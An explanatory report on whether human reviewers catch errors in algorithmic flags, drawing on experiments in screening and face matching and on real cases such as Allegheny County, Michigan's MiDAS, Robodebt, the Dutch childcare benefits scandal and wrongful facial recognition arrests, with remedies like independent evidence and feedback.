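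An earlier airport experiment, *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared letting screeners clear alarms on screen with acting on every alarm automatically. Automatic action detected more explosives but produced slightly more false alarms. This may be a good trade-off in baggage screening, because a false alarm usually delays a passenger by only a few minutes.

### When review reduces errors

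Whether a reviewer reduces the total number of errors depends on the precision of the flags as well as on the reviewer's skill. If p is the precision, f the share of false flags that the reviewer rejects and t the share of true flags that the reviewer rejects, the review removes (1 − p) × f errors per flag and creates p × t new ones. It reduces the total when

p < f / (f + t)

Volunteers in the face-matching experiment rejected 79% of the false matches in the strictest band and 33% of the true ones. At those rates, review reduces errors only if fewer than about 70% of flags are correct. It would help with a watchlist search that produces mostly false matches, but would add errors at a passport gate where nearly every match is correct. The X-ray inspectors rejected 90% of false flags and 10% of true ones, so their review would reduce errors until about 90% of flags were correct.

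The formula counts both kinds of error equally, which is often wrong. Airport screeners who dismiss half of the alarms on well-hidden explosives might still reduce the total number of errors, because false alarms are so common, but that would not make their review a success. An agency has to weigh the errors by the harm they cause, as it does when it sets the threshold.

Precision also changes how reviewers behave, so an agency cannot simply use f and t from an experiment with a different share of true flags. The table compares the main experiments with the task of reviewing a real flag.

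| Experiment | Similar to a real review | Different from a real review |
|---|---|---|
| Hügli and colleagues | Professionals checked alarms that were mostly false | Simulated bags |
| Edakoth and colleagues | Real false matches by commercial software | Untrained people, hidden verdict |
| Kokje and colleagues | Visible verdict | Mostly students, verdict usually right |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Professionals could overrule the AI | Choice between two applicants, no flag |
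| Goulas and colleagues | Professionals could correct a harmful judgement from evidence | One exercise, no real consequences |
| Beck and colleagues | People checked suggestions against a source | No person affected, no specialist knowledge |
| Sele and Chugunova | People could change the software's result | No new evidence, a numerical prediction |

The airport experiment is the closest match, but its lowest precision, 30%, is still far above the 1.8% in the border example. It also concerns objects that a screener can look for in an image. For flags based on travel or payment patterns, the nearest evidence comes from the experiments on emissions figures and maths predictions. People did badly in both, but they had no professional experience and could not ask for more information.

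## What has happened when agencies relied on human review?

Human review has worked best where reviewers had their own evidence and could stop a case, and worst where the person under suspicion had to prove the software wrong. In a child welfare office in Pennsylvania, staff often did not follow faulty risk scores. Benefit agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and either nobody checked the flags or the check changed little.

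### Faulty risk scores in Allegheny County

The best field evidence that review can work comes from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Its child welfare hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and the county cannot investigate them all. Call workers decide which calls to "screen in", meaning a social worker visits the family.

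In August 2016 the county gave these workers a program that uses government records to predict whether the authorities will place a child outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. It turns the predictions into a score from 1 to 20. If the placement score is 18 or more, the program labels the call "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

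A fault in the program made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so it could overlook, for example, a family's history with child welfare services. Most of the scores workers saw were still correct or nearly so, but some were much too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the workers' decisions. They analysed 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, leaving out those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

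| Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All calls, before and after the program arrived | about 45% |
| Correct score high enough for the mandatory label, before the program | 58% |
| Correct score high enough for the mandatory label, after | 71% |
| Workers saw the mandatory label | 66% |
| Workers saw the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Workers saw a score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
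| Workers saw a score of 11 to 15, other calls | about 30% |

The workers used the program but did not follow it blindly. They screened in more of the high-risk calls once they had it, but when a score was too low, they screened in the call about twice as often as other calls with similar scores. The visits mostly supported these decisions. Among the families visited with scores in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

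Scores that were too high matter more here because they are the equivalent of a false flag, but the evidence on them is weaker. Workers rejected 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. Below the top of the scale, they treated scores that were too high much like correct ones. They may still have been right to screen in some of the 57% with mistaken mandatory labels, because a family whose correct score was 17 instead of 18 might well need a visit.

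In this study, a "correct" score is only the score the program would have predicted from the right data. The results therefore suggest that workers can make up for missing data, but they don't show whether workers notice when the program makes a wrong prediction from the right data.

The workers may not have noticed the errors. Someone who hears an alarming call and reads a long family history might screen the call in without realising that the score is too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if the program had shown the data behind each score. They add that the display could have discouraged workers from opening the original records, which would have made misses more likely.

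This observational study covers decisions made almost a decade ago. The workers had learned the job before the program existed, and they could hear the caller's account and search the county's records. Staff who have always worked with a score might depend on it more.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later estimated that following the county's program alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the screen-in rates for Black and white children. The workers' actual decisions produced a gap of nine points. The main result held when the researchers repeated the analysis with updated data from the county. The smaller gap is further evidence that the workers were making their own judgements, though it does not prove that their decisions were more accurate.

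### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud. It compared what people had reported when they claimed benefits with their employers' records. If the two disagreed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, with about ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when they found work. If nobody replied, the software could record a finding of fraud without human involvement. The claimant then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest.

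The agency later reopened its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in 2017.

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

People often quote an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier count covering 22,427 of the automated findings.

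The lower error rate for findings with human involvement is more likely due to differences in the cases from the start than to staff catching errors. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random. If 85% of flags had been wrong in both groups, staff would have had to reject about 86% of the false flags, without rejecting a single true one, to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%. Even with a person involved, about 10,000 findings wrongly accused someone of deliberate dishonesty.

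The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2016 to 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. The software compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records, then spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

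Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. Her tax record shows A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have failed to report A$1,000 each time she truthfully reported no income.

Before Robodebt, government officers investigated these discrepancies and could require an employer to provide payslips. Under the scheme, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, often with payslips that were several years old. If they did not, the department generally used the average to calculate a debt. In the early version of the scheme, this could happen without an officer looking at the case.

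In 2021, a court approved a settlement covering about 433,000 people. The Australian government had raised A$1.76 billion in debts against them without a proper legal basis. Some of them had reported their income incorrectly, but the government had no right to treat their average income as proof of what they earned in a particular fortnight.

A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. But returning people to the process would not have been enough, because an officer who applied the same average without asking for payslips would have reached the same unlawful result. Later versions of the scheme gave recipients more help from staff but still used averaging.

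Some reviewers did identify the problem. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted the rulings for the people who had appealed and did not challenge them in court, but it kept using averages for everyone else for more than two years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

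Starting in 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a self-learning program to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. Staff then examined the highest-scoring applications. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the program had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator, and that this was discriminatory and unlawful.

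Unlike many of the people in Michigan, parents with high scores had a person look at their files. But the human rights organisation Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the program gave staff no reason for the score. An official could ask for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, and would often find something missing in a complicated application. Officials might have found similar gaps if they had examined low-scoring families just as closely, so the gaps did not necessarily confirm the suspicion.

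Under the rules at the time, a parent who made a small mistake, such as failing to prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, might have to return a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal criticised this "all or nothing" approach in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), and found that the authority had paid too little attention to individual circumstances. It also blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, which had upheld the approach until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

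By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. This total includes parents the software did not flag, because investigators also pursued whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to every family that used them. It is therefore not a count of the software's false positives.

### Arrests after face recognition matches

When American police use facial recognition, the software compares a picture, such as one from a shop's camera, with a database and returns photos of the people who look most similar. All of them may be innocent, because the culprit may not be in the database. Police departments therefore often have a policy of treating a match only as a lead. Investigators need other evidence to reach probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest.

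In June 2026, CBS News reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years (*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*). The true number is probably higher, because an innocent person may never learn that a face search led the police to them.

One of the longest detentions followed an investigation in Fargo, North Dakota. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old grandmother at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that the police treated the facial recognition match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police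 show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same mistake in Florida.

A written policy gives little protection if an investigator does not follow it, as allegedly happened in Florence, Kentucky. Police there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face recognition match. His complaint says that department policy allowed officers to use such matches as leads but not to establish a suspect's identity. It alleges that the detective relied on the match alone and did not adequately verify who Osorio was.

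The police jailed Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. If the complaint is right, the detective could have checked this before the arrest.

He sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also declined, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from paying damages. The court has not yet decided whether the complaint is true.

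Looking at the two photographs again would have been weak corroboration, because the software chose Osorio's picture for its resemblance to the suspect. In laboratory tests, untrained volunteers have accepted about a fifth of the closest lookalikes as matches. For the same reason, a witness who picks the same person from a set of photographs may add little evidence. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested, Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or because of a photo line-up held directly after one. They must first find independent evidence that links the person to the crime.

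If the police apply for an arrest warrant, a judge also reviews the case, but normally sees only what the officer puts in the application. If the application describes a face match as an identification, the judge may not know there is anything to question.

### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was holding a bag of Doritos. The school system uses a program called Omnilert to search images from thousands of security cameras for guns, and the program raised an alert.

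Under the county's procedure, trained safety staff review each alert and either validate it, in which case they notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody takes further action. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department facilitator review it and cancel it |
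| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The police pointed guns at the teenagers, handcuffed them and searched them. The safety staff had correctly rejected the flag 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported later that year. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone, which could make the later cancellation message easy to overlook. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news site, the principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff, and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in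 the police department.

The principal was supposed to receive alerts for information only. But the principal, like anyone, could still report a gun, and the precinct received the report as a new emergency, with no notice that the alert had been cancelled. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

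On 17 November 2026, the four teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. Their complaint alleges that before the alert reached the school system, Omnilert's own reviewers looked at it and missed the error, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* that the complaint also alleges the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The school system did have a protocol for cancelling alerts, so the stronger criticism is that this protocol did not prevent an armed response after a cancellation.

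The alert gave a 90% probability of a gun, according to the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). Yet The Banner reports that the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required staff to contact the police. If other alerts came with similar figures, the 90% was not a real probability, and it may have made this alert seem far more reliable than it was.

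Allen's grandfather believes the software is biased against Black people. The inspector general found no evidence of this and explained that the program analyzes objects, not race or gender. This design rules out race as a direct input, but the program could still have a higher error rate for some groups.

The inspector general advised the school system to review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train school and police staff twice a year. The students' lawyers want the police dispatch system to log cancellations automatically. They also want dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone and to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. The lawyers' proposals address the failure more directly because they would still work if a principal missed a message.

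### What separates the cases

The table compares what reviewers could check, whether they could stop the case, and who had to produce the evidence.

| Case | Evidence beyond the flag | Power to stop the case | Who had to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | The call and the county's records | Yes, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | The agency investigated |
| Michigan | The claimant's answers, if any | Often no reviewer | The claimant had to disprove fraud |
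| Robodebt | Payslips, if the recipient had them | Often no reviewer in the early version | The recipient had to disprove the debt |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The parents' documents, but no reason for the score | Yes, within very strict rules | The parents had to justify the benefit |
| Florence, Kentucky | Where the suspect had been | Yes | The police in law, Osorio in practice |
| Baltimore County | The camera image | Over the alert, but not the police response | The police, who searched the students first |

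Independent information seems to matter more than having a person in the process. Allegheny's workers could learn things from a caller that were not in any database. According to the complaint, the detective in Florence could have obtained such information but did not. The Baltimore reviewers had only the image, but that was enough to see what a boy was holding. An officer can't tell from an average income what someone earned in a particular fortnight, however carefully the officer checks it.

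Good information is of little use if the reviewer's decision does not bind anyone else. In both Baltimore and Australia, someone found the mistake but the organisation carried on. The Baltimore safety staff could close an alert in their own system but could not stop the police from responding to a telephone call about it. The Australian tribunal had more formal power, but its decisions applied only to the cases before it.

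The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody finds any evidence. If an agency has to prove its case, an unanswered letter doesn't by itself create a debt. In Michigan and Australia it did, so the people most likely to lose were those who had moved house, thrown away old payslips or not understood the letter. Shifting the burden also saved the agencies work, since sending a letter costs much less than obtaining payslips from an employer. An agency that has to pay to gather the evidence has a reason to raise fewer weak flags.

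These cases are not a representative sample of human review. Journalists and inquiries investigate failures that hurt many people or produce shocking footage, and hardly anyone reports on a reviewer who quickly clears an innocent person. In Baltimore County, staff dealt with more than 99% of alerts without calling the police, and nearly all of those cases are unknown to the public. The Allegheny study, on the other hand, may make human review look better than it usually is. The county chose to disclose the fault in its scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues describe such disclosure as uncommon. An agency whose staff had followed the faulty scores might have been less willing to disclose them.

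The cases therefore show how review can fail but not how often it does. Michigan's figures come closest to a failure rate because the agency reopened more than 62,000 findings, whether or not anyone had complained. But they cover only people the agency had accused of fraud, not those whose flags its staff had rejected.

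## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what helps?

Reviewers miss errors because they trust the system too much, get used to the kind of case they usually see, run short of time, or fear the consequences of clearing a flag more than those of confirming it. The best-supported remedies are giving reviewers evidence of their own, having them judge that evidence before they see the system's answer, and telling them how their past decisions turned out. Explanations of the system's output have mostly helped less than hoped, and a small bonus made no difference.

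### Trust in the system

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Someone who reviews only flags is mainly at risk of the first mistake.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured that risk. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them as normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, though, wrong suggestions misled many very experienced radiologists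 too. Both studies were small.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they believe the system's judgement is better than their own. The experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which online workers checked emissions figures, supports the second explanation. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

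A short run of good or bad results did not change this trust. The researchers made the first three figures correct for half of the workers and wrong for the other half, and both groups treated the remaining seven in much the same way. An agency probably can't make its reviewers sceptical by showing them a few mistakes at the start.

### Rare cases and frequent false alarms

People miss a target more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives figures from the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The effect also appears when people compare faces. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, participants missed 25% of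 the pairs that showed different people when such pairs made up half of the test, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth.

In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, participants made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer. People who review flags can therefore err in either direction, depending on how many flags are correct. In the earlier border example, only 1.8% of flags are correct, so real smugglers are rare and a reviewer will tend to dismiss true flags. This is the "cry-wolf effect" that researchers saw in airport screeners. If nearly all flags are correct, innocent people are the rare case, and the reviewer will tend to confirm the few false flags. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) describes this second kind of error. When most pairs of fingerprints match, people more often declare that two different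 people's prints are the same.

More precise software can make reviewers worse at protecting innocent people, because reviewers who see fewer false flags become less likely to recognise one. The number of innocent people with a confirmed flag may still fall, because the software raises fewer false flags.

The evidence is less consistent for faces than for other images. Kokje and colleagues cite two studies in which the share of mismatched faces did not significantly affect performance, and one in which it did.

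### Time and effort

Checking a flag takes attention, and people pay less attention when they have too much to do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and found that people were especially likely to skip an independent check of automated advice when they were under a heavy mental load. The evidence on deadlines alone is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task.

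A little extra work can also make reviewers less likely to reject figures. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These workers let more mistakes through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

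In a welfare office, one kind of mistake would not harmlessly offset the other. If a caseworker has to write a paragraph to reject a flag but can confirm it with one click, stopping a claimant's payments takes less effort than continuing them. An office can remove this imbalance by asking for reasons in both cases.

### Unequal blame

Suppose a caseworker expects 20 times as much trouble for clearing a fraudster as for wrongly stopping an honest person's payments. The formula for setting a threshold then implies that she is better off confirming any flag with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being right. If the office considers the two mistakes equally bad, it wants her to confirm only flags that are more likely right than wrong. She will then confirm every flag with a 5% to 50% chance of being right, against the office's policy, even if she judges the evidence perfectly and has no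 automation bias.

Reviewers may be blamed more for clearing a fraudster or terrorist than for confirming a flag on an innocent person. The missed offender may appear in the newspapers, and the reviewer's signature is on the file, while an innocent traveller who misses a flight seldom finds out who confirmed the flag.

The evidence that fear of blame changes decisions is indirect. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) cites a Human Rights Watch report which found that American judges often overruled risk scores in ways that harmed defendants. It also cites Stevenson and Doleac, who estimated that if judges had followed the algorithm's recommendations, they would have sent considerably fewer people to prison without any loss of public safety. Both findings are consistent with judges fearing blame for a released defendant's next crime, but also with judges believing in harsher sentences.

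To stop reviewers being blamed more for wrongly clearing a flag than for wrongly confirming one, managers would have to find both kinds of error and examine them equally seriously. No change to the reviewer's display will remove this imbalance.

### Judging the evidence first

One way to reduce reliance on the system is to have the reviewer decide before seeing its answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think when they might otherwise take a shortcut.

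*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a clinic that used this order for real patients. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either suspected cancer, or if the AI gave the image its highest risk score, the case went to a meeting of both radiologists and a programme director, who could then see what the AI had found.

*What is Human in Judgment?* used the same order in its experiment with West Point cadets and members of the public. Participants first classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone who received advice had already given an answer, so the experiment does not show how much the order helped.

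This remedy is harder to apply to flags, because a reviewer who receives only flagged cases knows before opening each file that the software flagged it. The agency would have to mix in unflagged cases and hide which ones were flagged. Adding one unflagged case for every flag would double the reviewers' work, but it would also give the agency some information about the cases the software should have flagged and didn't.

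### A second reader

Breast screening offers the best recent evidence on second readers, because doctors can later find out who had cancer. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and others arbitrate if they disagree. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced one of the two readers with Google's AI, using old images of 45,602 women. The table counts a woman as flagged before arbitration if either reader flagged her.

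| | Cancers flagged | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers, before arbitration | 55.7% | 91.3% |
| Two human readers, after arbitration | 48.0% | 96.5% |
| One human reader and AI, before arbitration | 65.4% | 88.2% |
| One human reader and AI, after arbitration | 49.2% | 96.8% |

The shares of cancers caught look low because the totals include cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later, some of which nobody could have seen on the first image.

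With the AI, arbitration removed most of the false alarms. Of about 5,300 women without cancer whom the AI or the first reader had flagged, the arbitrators cleared about 3,900. They also cleared nearly 120 women who had cancer or developed it during the follow-up. The AI had flagged many cancers early, but the arbitrators' decisions removed almost all of this benefit.

The arbitrators cleared 93 women with cancer whom the AI had rightly flagged. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of them, and in 36 of these cases the AI had marked the wrong spot. The arbitrators looked there, found nothing and cleared the women. They could hardly have done better with that information. In another 24 cases the AI had marked only the correct spot, and the arbitrators still cleared the women.

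Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms for comparison, against half of all the women in the AI group whose cases went to arbitration. These earlier images may have misled the reviewers in some cases, for instance if a suspicious area had not changed since the last visit.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, known as the GEMINI study, tested an AI on current patients. The AI flagged an additional 1,345 women. Experienced readers recalled only 55 of them for further tests, and 11 of those had cancer. The readers dismissed over half of the extra flags after looking at earlier images. They spent no longer on about 90% of the flags than on a routine mammogram, which takes about a minute. The readers worked quickly but did not defer to the AI, and they had relevant evidence on file that it did not use.

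A second reader who can see the first reader's answer is less independent. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed images on which an AI or another radiologist had already marked suspicious areas. Across 1,760 decisions, each about one breast, they cleared 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms and found 20 of the 52 cancers the first readers had missed. But they also dismissed 13 of 316 cancers and raised 55 new false alarms.

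When a first opinion was equally wrong, the odds that the radiologists would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI as if it came from a colleague. They corrected a mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew that the AI had made the marks, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. An agency could easily tell its reviewers which opinions come from software, at no cost. But the Greek teachers who corrected unfairly harsh grades deferred slightly more to an AI than to a colleague, so the label may not help everywhere.

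### Deciding which cases people should see

An agency could also give reviewers only the cases where they are likely to do better than the software. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this idea at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The AI model GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true.

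In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's rating of how likely each statement was to be true. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But whether people improved on the AI depended on how certain its rating was. When the rating was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, a clear improvement. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They also made less effort when the rating was more certain, spending about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50%.

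The second stage compared different ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without the AI's rating | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the rating | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three levels, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| The AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the rating | 74.7% |
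| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the rating | 74.9% |

Almost all of the improvement over the AI alone came from dividing the cases. Showing people the AI's rating for the uncertain cases added only 0.2 percentage points, a gain that may be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the participants' overconfidence in their own knowledge would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, but correcting their neglect of the AI's rating would have raised it by only 0.1. In an earlier study involving Agarwal, professional radiologists instead judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. Training that helps one group might therefore do little for the other.

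People can add less to the accuracy of newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The researchers predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw the model's rating and decided every case themselves. It would reach 86.7% under the best division of work, with people deciding about 14% of the cases and the model deciding the rest. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model as participants in 2024 responded to the old one.

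An agency can't copy this policy unchanged for rare events, because the policy counts both kinds of error equally. A flagged traveller in the border example has a 1.8% chance of being a smuggler. The experiment would treat that as a confident prediction of innocence, so the policy would clear every flag without human review, which would be right about 98% of the time but catch no smugglers. The method can weight the two errors differently, but the agency would first have to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and measure how its own reviewers perform.

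### Test cases and feedback

Some agencies could plant test cases among the real ones so that reviewers see the rare kind more often, but the results of this approach are not encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing responses and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but this also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not lead screeners to detect more cancers than having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, returned to the idea but describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

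Planted cases are still useful for measuring reviewers, because the agency knows the right answer. If reviewers confirm 60 of 100 planted flags on innocent people, managers learn that reviewers got 60% of those cases wrong, which they couldn't learn from an overturn rate.

Feedback on real decisions has done better. Walter describes an online experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton, in which participants received advice from a biased algorithm. Feedback on past decisions helped them recognise the bias and make better decisions. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task, the algorithm and the reviewer stay the same. Feedback also requires the agency to find out what happened after the decision, which Austria's passenger information unit, for example, generally does not do.

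### Explanations, written rules and bonuses

The same experiment tested the effect of giving participants a simple explanation of how the algorithm worked. More participants recognised the bias, but their decisions did not improve on average, perhaps because knowing that advice is biased does not tell a person what the right answer is.

Other research supports this. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can even make people rely on AI more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, a reviewer can check "The passport number matches record 4417" in seconds, while "Unusual travel pattern" sounds like a reason but gives the reviewer nothing to check.

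Written criteria, which the EU's Court of Justice requires for reviewing flagged air passengers, have a similar weakness. In the emissions experiment, workers had the rules in front of them but still missed most of the errors they could recognise only by applying them. A rule helps only if the reviewer understands it and has the facts to apply it.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the workers in that experiment an extra £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth, but accuracy stayed the same. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. The researchers also suggest that the workers were already trying their best, in which case a larger bonus would not have helped.

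### Showing uncertainty and choosing visible errors

A screening system can mark the results on which reviewers should not rely on it. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system that sorts its results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain results, and advises radiologists to use their own judgement on the uncertain ones. Radiologists using it detected 95% of cancers (93% in the article's summary), compared with 73.3% with an ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI. They did not raise significantly more false alarms. The researchers presented these results at a conference, and one of them, Manisha Bahl, said that larger studies were needed.

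The improvement is much greater than the one at MIT, where showing the AI's exact rating worked no better than showing three levels. Besides displaying a number, the mammography system told radiologists how to use each result. The wording of such advice can also matter. *The message matters* found that changing a computer's recommendation affected how many rare cancers people detected.

The face-matching experiment with four commercial programs suggested that an agency choosing between systems with similar error rates should prefer the one whose mistakes its reviewers can recognise. Sossavi and colleagues found that correction rates also differed within a single program. Their radiologists corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless lumps. A system that mostly made the first kind of mistake would be safer to use with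 human review, even if it made slightly more mistakes in total. The agency would have to test the software and the reviewers together to find out which mistakes the reviewers correct.

### Green's criticism

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that governments have relied on human review without checking that it works. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, 20 of which restrict solely automated decisions. He found that the policies hardly ever cited evidence that people could provide the required oversight, and that most research suggested they could not.

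He sees a second flaw that follows from the first. A rule requiring human review makes a faulty system look acceptable, because officials can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. If the system makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who may have had little chance of noticing it. On this view, an ineffective review rule is worse than none, because without it the agency would have to defend the algorithm itself.

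Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it needs the algorithm, with evidence that the planned form of review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then examine this justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. If the system violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a reviewer.

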